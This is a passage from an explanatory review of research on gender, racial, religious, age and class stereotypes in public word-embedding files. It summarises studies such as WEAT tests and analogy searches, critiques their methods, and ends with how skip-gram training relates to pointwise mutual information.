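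In GloVe, the vocabulary of the technology industry is about as male as common English words, although company names such as "Microsoft" and "Intel" lean clearly male. The researchers collected 965 words close to the names of companies such as Google and Nvidia. Half of them had at least a small male association and 24 per cent had at least a small female one, compared with 50 and 23 per cent of the 10,000 most frequent words.

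Most of the words on every list in the survey are nouns, although its abstract describes the top male words as typically verbs. Whether male or female words include more verbs depends on the embedding. Among the 10,000 most frequent words on each side in fastText, 613 of the male words and 482 of the female words were verbs. In GloVe, 594 of the male words and 769 of the female words were verbs.

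In both files, more adjectives were associated with women than with men, but the gap was large in GloVe (857 against 495) and small in fastText (570 against 524). Caliskan and colleagues suggested that writers describe women more because they treat them as the exception, which fits the GloVe result better than the fastText one.

Lastly, they compared the gender scores with human ratings of nearly 20,000 words. Words closer to women tended to be rated as slightly more pleasant, and words closer to men as slightly more powerful and active. The correlations were weak. Across the full list, the strongest was 0.20, between male association and power in GloVe.

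### "People" lies closer to "men"

A masculine default should also appear in words for people in general. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested this with fastText vectors trained on Common Crawl. They compared 30 words for people, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men.

The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average cosine similarities differed by only 0.017, but consistently enough to give a medium effect (d = 0.465). Smaller differences in the same direction appeared for 538 personality traits (d = 0.286) and 252 verbs that describe what people do (d = 0.264).

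English writers have long used "he" for a person of unknown gender, but this does not explain the result, since Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern after removing such words from the male list. The pattern also held when they left out each word in turn and when they repeated the studies with GloVe vectors. Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the corpus, so a simple surplus of text about men does not explain the result either.

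The study also found that words for women were closer to traits that people regard as typically female, such as "compassionate", than to typically male ones, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both. A WEAT score would show a stereotype here, but not that all of it came from the words for women, because WEAT subtracts one difference from the other.

This evidence is not strong for traits, where the p-values for the women's words were 0.039 in one list and 0.049 in another. It is clearer for verbs, with a p-value below 0.001. If the pattern is real, the vectors associate men with a wider range of human qualities than they do women.

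These findings and the survey's, in which adjectives were more common on the female side, can both be true of the same embedding file because the two studies measured different things. The survey took equal numbers of female and male words and counted the adjectives in each set, while Bailey and colleagues took a fixed list of traits and measured which gender they were closer to on average.

### Other languages

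In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) looked for the career–family stereotype outside English. They used fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and a second set trained on film and television subtitles. Native speakers translated the test words for every language except Filipino, for which the researchers used dictionaries. Names like John and Amy have no real translations, so the researchers replaced them with words such as "man" and "woman".

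The researchers then compared each language with the results of an online Implicit Association Test of the same stereotype, taken by about 657,000 people from 39 countries. In countries whose main language had a stronger career–family association in its vectors, people tended to show a stronger association in the test. The correlation was 0.48 for the Wikipedia vectors and 0.50 for the subtitle vectors. The first figure is imprecise because it is based on only 25 languages, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.74. Participants also reported how strongly they linked men with careers, but their answers did not reliably correlate with the vectors.

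The correlation does not establish that language teaches people the stereotype. Lewis and Lupyan pointed out that a culture's existing stereotypes could shape both its texts and its people's reactions, or that a third factor could influence both. For example, countries with older populations had stronger associations in the test.

Grammatical gender makes such comparisons difficult. In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is a feminine noun and appears with the same articles and adjective endings as "mujer" (woman), so its vector may lean towards the female side for grammatical reasons alone. Occupations pose another problem because English has one word, "nurse", where Spanish has "enfermero" for a man and "enfermera" for a woman, and each form should lean towards its own gender.

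*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) separates two directions in Spanish and French fastText vectors, one based on words that are male or female by definition and one that captures grammatical gender. In the Spanish vectors, the masculine and feminine forms of occupations were still not symmetric, and grammar alone did not explain all of the imbalance.

Lewis and Lupyan instead matched the forms, comparing words for women with feminine words such as "niñas" (girls). They found no reliable difference in the strength of people's implicit stereotypes between the 12 languages with grammatical gender and the 13 without. Implicit stereotypes tended to be stronger in languages where a larger share of occupations had separate male and female titles, like "waiter" and "waitress" (a correlation of 0.57).

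*Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders* (Young, 2020) describes a study of text in 45 languages that did find an effect of grammatical gender. That study concerned prejudice against women, whereas Lewis and Lupyan measured the link between men and careers, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

### Accurate associations and demeaning ones

Some of the associations are what Caliskan and colleagues called "veridical", meaning that they match reality. For example, the embeddings associate "nurse" with women, and most nurses are women. Other associations, such as the one between women and sexual insults, reflect no such fact and degrade women. Many findings fall between the two. The link between women and family, for example, partly reflects how people divide work at home, but it also reflects an expectation about how they should.

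An accurate association can still do harm when a program applies it to an individual. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that uses word vectors to find computer science doctoral students at a university. Two students' pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. Because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, the search engine ranks John's page higher. The share of women in computing is irrelevant because both are computer science students. If employers use the search, Mary becomes harder to find, which helps preserve the gender imbalance reflected in the vectors.

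The correlation of 0.90 measures accuracy only for American employment in 2015, and published embeddings do not change when the workforce does. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the 2017 study, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) warned that a system that stops learning once in use could perpetuate old biases for a long time. They reserved the word "prejudice" for biases with harmful consequences and argued that no algorithm can identify these from the data alone, because doing so requires knowledge of the society and the system's purpose.

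Positive stereotypes can also put women at a disadvantage. Bolukbasi and colleagues cited the psychologists Glick and Fiske, who use the term "benevolent sexism" for attitudes that credit women with pleasant qualities such as helpfulness. If "attractive" is close to words for women and "professional" is further from them, a system that searches for professionals may leave women out.

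## Which racial, ethnic and religious stereotypes have been found?

In the 840-billion-token GloVe file, first names common among European Americans lie closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans do. In other tests, the public files associated Hispanic names with illegal immigration, and Muslims with violence and terrorism. The evidence is strongest for African American names. Fewer researchers have studied religion, and some of their methods are weaker.

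### Why first names stand in for race

The obvious words for testing racial stereotypes, "black" and "white", are also colours, so their vectors blend both meanings. Names such as "Latoya" don't have a second meaning, and psychologists had already published lists of names for the Implicit Association Test.

Name vectors contain information about race. *What's in a Name?* (2019) sorted people's names from a collection of biographies into 12 clusters, using only the names' vectors. Six clusters consisted mostly of white people's names, and three consisted mostly of non-white people's names.

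A name's vector only partly reflects how people write about a racial group, although tests with names treat it as if it reflected nothing else. Names also differ by sex, by generation and in how common they are, and few belong to one group alone. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) sorted more than 6,000 American first names into groups by their vectors. They estimated that the group that included Dashaun, Jamell and Demetrius was 32 per cent Black and 59 per cent white. "Matthew" is on the European American lists in the tests below, although its vector also reflects text about Black men called Matthew.

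### Names and pleasant words

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran three WEAT tests on the 840-billion-token GloVe file. Each compared European American and African American first names with pleasant and unpleasant words:

| Names | Pleasant and unpleasant words | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from the original Implicit Association Test | 25 of each | 1.41 | below 0.00000001 |
| Names from a résumé experiment | the same 25 of each | 1.50 | below 0.0001 |
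| Names from the résumé experiment | 8 of each, from a later study | 1.28 | below 0.001 |

In all three, the European American names were closer to the pleasant words. The psychologists had found the same association in 26 people, with an effect size (d) of 1.17.

In the résumé experiment, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to 1,300 job advertisements and changed only the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview.

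Caliskan-Islam and colleagues connected this experiment with the vectors by assuming that closeness to pleasant words corresponds to an invitation. Employers favoured the same set of names whose vectors were closer to pleasant words, but this doesn't show that they got their preference from language. The vectors and the employers' preference could both reflect attitudes that already existed.

The researchers dropped some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, along with the same number of European American names to keep the lists equal. For the résumé names, this left 16 of the original 18 in each list. The results therefore apply to the more common African American names. A name's frequency can also affect its score, which is a problem for the whole method.

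The list of 25 unpleasant words includes "murder", "assault", "jail" and "poverty", so a name could score badly because it often appears in reports about crime or hardship. The list of eight contains only more general terms, such as "horrible", "nasty" and "awful", and d was still 1.28. Crime reporting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The researchers repeated the tests on the Google News file, and the results were again statistically significant.

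Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, checked seven public files: Google News, four GloVe files and two fastText files. He drew a line from names popular among white Americans to names popular among African Americans. He then placed on it 3,623 words that a standard text-analysis dictionary labels positive or negative. In most files, the negative words tended to lie towards the African American end. Sixteen other word lists gave a similar result, and so did the original list when he randomly removed three quarters of the names.

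Results were mixed for words that name an ethnic group directly, such as "Whites", "Hispanics", "Asians" and "African-Americans", with some files leaning one way, some the other, and some neither. The main dictionary showed no overall bias against the nouns for African Americans, while most of the other lists showed a very slight one. For Hispanics and Asians, the associations were mostly small and inconsistent. A result for first names therefore doesn't automatically apply to the words for the group. One possible reason for the difference is that writers use "African-Americans" in discussions of population or politics, whereas first names appear in stories about individuals.

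Rozado also pointed out that word lists of this kind often label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, though the first invites sympathy and the second describes a character flaw. A group could therefore score badly because people write about the wrongs done to it.

### Searching without a prepared list

Swinger and colleagues wrote a program that searches for associations itself. It needs a list of names, in this case from the US Social Security Administration, but no information about race and no list of stereotypes:

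1. Remove the fifth of the names that behave least like names. "May" and "Virginia", for example, mostly have other uses.
2. Sort the remaining names into 12 groups with similar vectors.
3. Sort the 30,000 most frequent lowercase words into 64 categories, such as food, occupations and crime.
4. Within each category, assign every word to the nearest group of names, and keep the three words that lean most strongly towards each group.
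5. Rotate all the name vectors together, in a random direction, and repeat the search. Do this 10,000 times.

The last step tests whether chance could explain the results. A random rotation keeps the names in the same groups but breaks any link between a group and particular words. If such rotations rarely produce an association as strong as the real one, the real one is probably not due to chance. Because a search this wide always turns up some coincidences, the researchers also limited the expected share of false findings to 5 per cent.

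The program found 235 significant associations in the Google News file, 160 in a fastText file and 442 in a GloVe file, both trained on web text. The researchers worked out the make-up of each group afterwards. They printed the names and the associations in separate tables, because some colleagues felt that people might be hurt to see their own name above a column of insults. The table below also describes the groups without listing names. Its words come from the associations that crowd workers rated as both most offensive and in line with society's stereotypes:

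| Group of names | File | Associated words |
|---|---|---|
| 95% male, 32% Black | Word2Vec | aggravated robbery, aggravated assault, felonious assault |
| 70% Hispanic | Word2Vec | illegal immigrant, drug trafficking, deported |
| 67% Hispanic | GloVe | cartel, undocumented, culpable |
| Muslim and South Asian names | Word2Vec | subcontinent, tribesmen, miscreants |
| Muslim and South Asian names | fastText | jihad, militants, caliphate |
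| Muslim and South Asian names | GloVe | turban, saree, hijab |

In the fastText file, the words for a mostly male group with many African American names included slurs.

The program looks for three words per group in every category, so it matched several groups of names with words about crime. In the Google News file, a group that was 95 per cent white was matched with "child endangerment" and "vehicular homicide", and a group with many continental European names was matched with "tax evasion". The stereotype is in the kind of crime, since the names of Black men were matched with violent robbery and other names with different offences.

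Many of the associations are harmless. A group of Israeli names was associated with "kosher", "hummus" and "bagel", and the Hispanic group in the same file was associated with "tortillas" and "salsa".

To find out which associations match common stereotypes, the researchers showed American crowd workers the 12 strongest sets from each file. The workers saw sets of three words and had to match them with groups of names according to what society believes, not what they believed themselves. They had about eight groups to choose from on average, so guessing would have been right about one time in eight. The most popular choice agreed with the program 65 per cent of the time:

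| File | Agreement with the program | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec Google News | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 48% | 24% |

This is good evidence that the program found real stereotypes, although the workers were not a typical sample. Many people in the pilot study didn't recognise the names, so the researchers set an entrance test, which only 37 per cent passed. They also paid a bonus for agreeing with other workers. That encouraged people to give the familiar answer, which the researchers wanted to know.

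The program can't find a stereotype about a group whose names it doesn't separate from the rest, so a group missing from its output may still face bias. No group of first names represented Asian Americans, possibly because many of them share first names with other Americans. In the GloVe file, no group of names was more than 15 per cent Black, even though WEAT had found a strong association with African American names in GloVe vectors.

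In the Google News file, a largely Asian group of surnames was associated with "migrant workers" and "maids". A group with many Jewish surnames was associated with "venture capitalist", "hedge fund managers" and "insider trading", and one with many Italian surnames was associated with "mobsters".

Deleting the names from a file would not remove these patterns. In the Google News file, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". "Hostess" and "volleyball" were both associated with a group of women's names, and "cab driver" and "cornerback" with the group of mostly male names that was 32 per cent Black. Swinger and colleagues checked thousands of such combinations, and 97 to 99 per cent in each file followed the same pattern. This is indirect bias, as with "receptionist" and "softball", but it can involve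 race as well as gender.

### Analogies from Reddit

Some of the harshest examples in this field don't come from a public file. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, trained their own Word2Vec vectors on about 56 million sentences that users in the United States had posted on Reddit. They reported these analogies, among others:

- black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen
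- asian is to laborer as black is to landowner
- jew is to greedy as muslim is to powerless
- muslim is to uneducated as christian is to intellectually

A single analogy can prove little. One of the first two analogies pairs "Black" with "homeless" and the other pairs it with "landowner", so a reader could use the same list to support opposite conclusions.

Manzini and colleagues trained the vectors five times and kept only the analogies that appeared every time. This guards against analogies that appear by chance in one training run. However, they published only a small subset of the results, so the selective reporting that Nissim and colleagues criticised is still a problem.

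The later version of the paper doesn't include its title's analogy, "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", among its examples. Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, looked for it in the Google News file using Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula for generating she–he analogies. It scored 0.07, while "cat is to kitten as dog is to puppy" scored 0.38 and two random directions would score about 0.05 on average. The analogy is therefore almost absent from the most widely studied Word2Vec file.

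Manzini and colleagues also measured the average cosine distance in their vectors between words for the groups and words from stereotypes about them. It was 0.89 for race and 0.86 for religion, where 1 means no similarity. Because the average covers every group and every stereotype, it can't show which groups are close to which stereotype words.

### Religion in the public files

The most consistent result on religion is that words for Muslims have more negative associations than words for Christians. In each of his seven files, Rozado drew a line from words for Christians to words for Muslims and placed positive and negative words on it. The negative words leaned mildly or moderately towards the Muslim end, and all 16 additional word lists gave the same overall result. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one file, training method or list of negative words.

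Violence and terrorism seem to be a large part of the association. *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists these cosine similarities for a GloVe file:

| Word | violent | terrorist |
|---|---|---|
| muslim | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| christian | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| jew | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The gap is large, but a report that Muslim leaders have condemned a terrorist attack places "muslim" near "terrorist" just as an accusation does. A program that uses the vectors can't distinguish these cases, so the association could do harm either way.

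Schlender and Spanakis also found a religious stereotype in the Google News file. They counted a stereotyped analogy as present if it scored above 0.15. "Christian is to judgemental as Muslim is to terrorist" scored 0.25, almost as high as the accurate "Muslim is to Islam as Christian is to Christianity" at 0.27.

That threshold seems too low. It admits both "Christian is to conservative as Muslim is to liberal" (0.18) and "Muslim is to conservative as Jew is to greedy" (0.17), which link Muslims to opposite political views. "Greedy", an old antisemitic stereotype, scored 0.21 when paired with "conservative" for Christians, but "hairy" scored 0.22. The list would be more convincing if it included neutral words for comparison. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes many bias studies for lacking such words and for using short word lists.

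The evidence about Jewish people is weaker than the evidence about Muslims. In the Google News file, the surnames linked to hedge funds and insider trading offer some support for a stereotype about money, because the search that found them didn't start from a list of stereotypes. But occupations and news events could also contribute to that link.

Three studies calculated an overall score for religion in more than one file. Two of them used WEAT. The third, by Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, introduced a measure called Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). They trained a simple classifier to tell positive words from negative ones by their vectors, and then had it estimate the probability that each religious term was negative. Each term's share of the total is p, and t is the number of terms:

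RNSB = Σ p × ln(p × t), summed over all the terms

If the classifier gives three religions probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 of being negative, their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and RNSB is about 0.15. If all three probabilities were 0.9, the shares would be equal and RNSB would be 0, even though the classifier rated every religion as negative. Like WEAT, RNSB only measures differences between groups.

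Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, averaged WEAT effect sizes over seven pairs of attribute lists. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies:

| Study | Religions compared | Measure | Word2Vec Google News | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popović and colleagues | Islam, Christianity, atheism | average WEAT effect size | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
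| Schlender and Spanakis | Christianity, Islam, Judaism | WEAT score | 0.39 | 0.68 | not tested |
| Sweeney and Najafian | the most frequent religious terms | RNSB | 0.10 | 0.37 | not tested |

Only the figures within a row are comparable. In every row, religious bias is stronger in GloVe than in the Google News file. Schlender and Spanakis thought this was natural because GloVe's text came from the open web, but the two files also differ in training method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

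These scores show that the files represent religions differently, but not which religion is represented most negatively, and Sweeney and Najafian published no ranking. Schlender and Spanakis used the same kind of classifier to compare religions in the Google News file, and it was most likely to label words related to Islam as negative.

That result didn't clearly hold for whole texts. Popović and colleagues added a word related to Islam or Christianity to the end of film reviews and measured the change in predicted sentiment. Across 15 trained classifiers, the added words could shift the score considerably, but they didn't consistently favour either religion.

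*On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) tested a program built on GloVe that classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If a Muslim person swapped a cap, it doesn't follow that a dishonest person did, but the program gave a probability of 0.97 that one sentence followed from the other. It made similar errors about Satanists, Rastafarians and Scientologists.

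These are the most extreme cases from a very large set. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes a test of this kind with 17 words for religious believers and 1,133,730 pairs of sentences. It also reports a version with 32 nationalities, in which the program answered wrongly for about a quarter of the pairs. The bias appeared smaller than in the corresponding gender test, but the tests used different words, so the comparison is only approximate.

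Sweeney and Najafian also scored national origins and got 0.62 for GloVe and 0.19 for the Google News file. In GloVe, the negative predictions for "Indian", "Mexican" and "Russian" rose and fell together, which suggests that a program could treat these groups unfairly in similar ways.

There is less research on people without a religion. Rozado found that several pre-trained embeddings place negative words closer to words for a lack of faith than to words for faith. Most of his word lists gave this result, but the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from WEAT gave the opposite. Because the direction depends on the word list, the result is too weak to count as an established stereotype.

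Religion has received little attention. Rozado's search in April 2019 found 28 papers on bias in word embeddings. Of these, 26 discussed gender and 15 discussed race or ethnicity, but only about a tenth mentioned religion. Rozado, Popović and colleagues, and Schlender and Spanakis all left Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists out of their comparisons. Swinger and colleagues found a group of names that mixes Hindu names such as Siddharth with Muslim names such as Ahmed, so an association between that group and "jihad" reveals little about how the vectors represent Hindus.

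## What do the vectors associate with age, illness and other traits?

In some public embedding files, words for older people are closer to unpleasant words than words for younger people are, and some files show the same pattern for poor people compared with rich people. Researchers have also reported associations with mental illness, looks and political views. There is less evidence for these associations than for those with gender or race, and the best-known age test gives different results for different files.

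### Names typical of young and old people

One of the ten WEAT tests that Caliskan and colleagues ran on the 840-billion-token GloVe file concerned age. The names for young people were Tiffany, Michelle, Cindy, Kristy, Brad, Eric, Joey and Billy. The names for old people were Ethel, Bernice, Gertrude, Agnes, Cecil, Wilbert, Mortimer and Edgar. The young names were closer to eight pleasant words, such as "joy" and "laughter", and the old names to eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony" and "failure". The effect size (d) was 1.21.

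On the Google News file the association disappeared. It was the only one of the ten tests to fail there, and Caliskan and colleagues pointed to the short lists and the rarity of the words in that corpus. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* reports a rerun on the same file and on a smaller GloVe file. The table shows d, with p-values in brackets, for the age test and for a test on illness:

| Tested on | Young and old names | Mental and physical illness |
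|---|---|---|
| People | 1.42 (about 43,000 participants) | 1.01 (135 participants) |
| GloVe 840B, Caliskan and colleagues | 1.21 (at most 0.01) | 1.38 (at most 0.01) |
| Google News, Caliskan and colleagues | −0.08 (0.57) | 1.30 (0.012) |
| Google News, rerun | 0.72 (0.077) | 1.38 (0.003) |
| GloVe 6B with 100 numbers per word, rerun | 0.75 (0.069) | 1.30 (0.007) |

The two teams got identical effect sizes on Google News for four of the other tests, so they probably handled the word lists for the age test differently. Each set has only eight names, so changing one or two can greatly affect the result.

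*Argument from Old Man's View* (2020), whose tests included vectors trained on three online debate portals, also reports that young people's names were closer to pleasant words. Across all its tests, however, the portal vectors' scores were mostly closer to a debiased set's scores than to GloVe's.

Names roughly indicate age because they belong to a generation. Texts that mention an Ethel or a Mortimer may be obituaries, family histories or old novels, which could link these names to unpleasant words without any hostility to old people. The lists also date from a 2002 study, and many people with the "young" names, such as Michelle and Brad, are now middle-aged.

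### Mental and physical illness

The illness test compares words for mental and physical illness with words for temporary things ("fleeting", "brief") and permanent ones ("chronic", "forever"), so it doesn't measure whether a group is liked. The mental illness words were closer to the temporary words. Psychologists had found the same association in people when studying stigma around depression, which is stereotyped as a passing mood.

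The result is more consistent than the one for age, but the word lists make it hard to interpret. The six words for mental illness are "sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed". Most of these describe ordinary, temporary feelings, and none is a diagnosis such as schizophrenia. The physical list includes "disease", "virus" and "cancer", and medical writers routinely use "chronic" and "persistent" with such words. The vectors could therefore produce this result simply by reflecting how people write about sadness and disease.

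### "Old" and "young" in sentiment analysis

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested the words "old" and "young" in sentiment analysis, software that labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use it, for example, to gauge opinions about their products.

Their sentences came from a community of older bloggers, many of whom write to challenge negative views of ageing. The researchers chose 121 sentences in which "old", "older" or "oldest" referred to people or ageing. They made a copy of each with "young", "younger" or "youngest" instead, and ran all 242 through 15 sentiment tools. The tools were 66 per cent more likely to label the "young" version positive, as opposed to neutral. For instance, a sentence about a man standing near the tide line got a less positive score with "old guy" than with "young guy". There was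 no clear difference in how often the tools labelled the two versions negative.

The 66 per cent figure is for tools that look words up in a scored list and were not validated on social media. The statistical model allowed the effect to vary by type of tool, and for otherwise similar tools that learn from labelled examples, the ratio falls from 1.66 to about 0.98 (1.66 × 0.59), which is practically no difference. When the 15 tools were tested individually, only four were significantly more likely to label the "young" sentences positive.

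This first experiment tested finished tools. To test word vectors, Díaz and colleagues took ten GloVe files, trained on Wikipedia and newswire, web pages or tweets, and used them to make adjectives "older" or "younger":

1. Start with one of the 500 most common English adjectives, such as "stubborn".
2. Subtract the vector for "young", add the vector for "old", and find the nearest word. In one file this was "obstinate".
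3. Do the reverse to get a "younger" version. In the same file this was "courageous".
4. As a control, find the word most similar to the original adjective, in this case "obstinate" again.
5. Put all three words into simple sentences about a man, a woman or a person who, for example, went to the movies, and run the sentences through the 15 tools.

The control is important because this arithmetic, like the analogy solver's, usually returns a different word from the original. Compared with the control, the "older" adjectives were 9 per cent less likely to get a positive label than a neutral one, and the "younger" adjectives were 9 per cent more likely. The gap between old and young is therefore about 20 per cent, much smaller than the 66 per cent in the first experiment. It is statistically significant, as even a slight difference would be with more than two million scores.

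The Wikipedia files showed the least bias and the Twitter files the most. The files also had vectors of different lengths, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the text caused the difference in bias. The age results are also uncertain because "old" describes cars, houses and jokes as well as people, while "young" mostly describes living things. In the first experiment the researchers had excluded sentences about old objects, but a static vector combines all of a word's uses.

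Lastly, they tried to reduce the bias by changing a classifier's training data. They trained a simple classifier on more than a million tweets, whose positive and negative labels came from the emoticons in them. They then tested it on 169 new pairs of "old" and "young" sentences and measured its average confidence that a sentence was positive:

| Training tweets | "Young" sentences | "Old" sentences | Gap |
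|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 |
| Only the 13,781 containing "old" or "young" | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 |
| All except those 13,781 | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 |

Removing about 1 per cent of the tweets cut the gap to roughly a tenth, and the classifier then gave different labels to only two of the 169 pairs. This is good evidence that the bias came from tweets that mentioned age.

However, the method did not change any word vectors. The classifier only counted words, so without those tweets it had little basis for treating "old" and "young" differently. A classifier that takes GloVe vectors as input would probably still treat "old" like the words closest to it. Díaz and colleagues warned that the method might not work for more complex models and did not address subtler stereotypes.

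### Women as younger than men

Age stereotypes can also depend on gender. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online material represents women as younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Their evidence comes from several sources, and most of it does not concern word vectors:

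| Source | Main result |
|---|---|
| Online images and videos | Women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles; on the film site IMDb, female celebrities were 6.5 years younger on average |
| Language models | Roles associated with men were also associated with older age |
| ChatGPT | Résumés written for women's names gave ages 1.6 years lower, and the highest scores went to older men |
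| Experiment with 459 people | People who had found an image of a woman in an occupation guessed a lower average age for it than people who had found an image of a man |

In the language analysis, the researchers placed 3,495 occupations and social roles on two scales, female to male and young to old. "Intern" and "secretary" were towards the young and female ends, and "chairman of the board" and "chief of staff" were towards the old and male ends. Positions on the two scales had a correlation of 0.87.

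That figure comes from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, not from Word2Vec, GloVe or fastText. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in eight other models. The training text of the nine models included Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter, so the nine may include some of the public word-vector files.

The correlation also compares different roles rather than women and men in the same role. Board chairmen tend to be older men, so one such example is weak evidence of a stereotype. The overall pattern is stronger evidence because, in the census, the share of women in an occupation is not correlated with the median age of its workers.

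### Combined groups

A static file has no single vector for "Black women". Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, got round this by combining two scores. For each of 100 personality traits, such as "friendly" or "greedy", they calculated whether it was closer to words for men or for women, and whether it was closer to words for white or for Black people. A trait that leaned female and Black counted towards Black women. The table shows how the traits were distributed:

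| Group | GloVe 840B | GloVe 6B | fastText Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% |

White men had the most traits in all three files. Charlesworth and colleagues described Black women as relatively invisible because of the 5 per cent in the first column. In the other two files, however, Black women had more traits than Black men, and in GloVe 6B they had slightly more than white women. When the researchers applied the method to BERT in three ways, white women had the most traits each time.

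These percentages show only the direction of each trait's association and ignore its strength. If most traits are associated slightly more with the words for white people, a small shift in the scale could move many of them into another group. The words for white people also include "American", which could be associated with traits just because it appears in many kinds of text.

The researchers checked the method on 143 occupations by comparing the GloVe 840B results with US employment figures. The method assigned 59 per cent of the occupations to white men, compared with 48 per cent in the employment figures, and 9 per cent to Black women, compared with 5 per cent. The researchers judged the overall match acceptable because the differences were not statistically significant.

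The method is less reliable for single words, such as the names of occupations, than for broad patterns. It put 57 per cent of occupations in the correct group for race and gender together, but labelling every occupation "white men" would have been right 48 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 69 per cent for occupations with a clear majority, such as those in which women held less than 30 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the jobs.

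To see how flattering the traits were, Charlesworth and colleagues first adjusted the scales so that each group had a similar number of traits. In GloVe 840B, social class then made the largest difference:

| Group | Share of positive traits |
|---|---|
| Rich women | 78% |
| Rich men | 70% |
| Poor men | 28% |
| Poor women | 18% |
| White men | 56% |
| White women | 50% |
| Black women | 48% |
| Black men | 43% |

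The gap between rich and poor is large, but "poor" also means "bad", as in "poor service", which could move its vector closer to negative words. The researchers reduced this problem by using several words for each class.

Adding up two separate scores can show that a trait leans both Black and female, but it can't detect a stereotype that people apply to Black women but not to Black people or women in general.

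### Class, looks and political views

Rozado's screening of seven public files, which found negative associations with African American names and with Islam, also covered several subjects that other researchers had rarely examined. With the same method, he found that negative words in most of the files leaned towards:

- working-class and middle-class people, compared with the upper class
- older people, compared with younger people
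- people with a plain appearance, compared with attractive people
- conservatives, compared with liberals.

His results on gender also differed from the usual account, with negative words often closer to words for males, especially boys. This is compatible with the stereotypes about women's work and fits the later survey by Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, in which words closer to women were rated slightly more pleasant.

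Rozado argued that researchers had overlooked these associations partly because of blind spots about which groups could be targets of bias. He also doubted that "bias" was a useful name for so many different associations, since their causes are often unclear. That doubt applies to his own findings, since negative words near "conservative", for example, could come from what critics of conservatives write or from the subjects that conservatives write about.

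The findings on age and class are better supported than those on looks and politics, because Díaz et al. and Charlesworth et al. reached similar results by other methods.

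## How does the training objective turn word counts into stereotypes?

Each of the three training programs starts with random vectors and, without any rules about women, Muslims or old people, adjusts them to fit the co-occurrences in the corpus as closely as possible. The training objective is the formula that defines how close the fit is. It is usually a loss, a number that gets smaller as the fit improves.

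All three losses use the dot product of two vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. During training, every word has two vectors. One (w) represents it as the word in question and the other (c) as a neighbour of other words.

### Word2Vec and pointwise mutual information

Mikolov and colleagues trained skip-gram, the version of Word2Vec that predicts neighbours, to tell real neighbours from random words. They called the method negative sampling:

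1. Take a word from the corpus, such as "nurse", and one of its neighbours, such as "hospital".
2. Draw k random words, for example five, to serve as false neighbours.
3. Calculate the probability that each neighbour is real, σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c)). A dot product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a dot product of −2 gives 0.12.
4. Change the vectors slightly, so that the probability rises for the real neighbour and falls for the random words.

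For one real neighbour c and k random words n, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(w · c) − Σ log σ(−w · n), summed over the k random words

Over billions of repetitions, the same two words come up sometimes as a real pair and sometimes as a false one. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the dot product that gives the lowest overall loss. If a pair comes up R times as real and F times as false, the best estimate of the probability that it is real is R / (R + F), and the dot product that produces this probability is log(R / F).

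Suppose that the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency. Then F is k × #(w) × #(c) / |D|, where |D| is the number of word pairs in the corpus and # is the number of pairs that contain a given word. The best dot product is therefore:

w · c = log [#(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would if the words were scattered at random. PMI is 0 when they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often.

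Levy and Goldberg concluded that skip-gram implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, shifted by log k. The table would have a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. The program never builds it, but multiplying the two sets of vectors together approximates its entries.

### Why equal counts can give an unequal result

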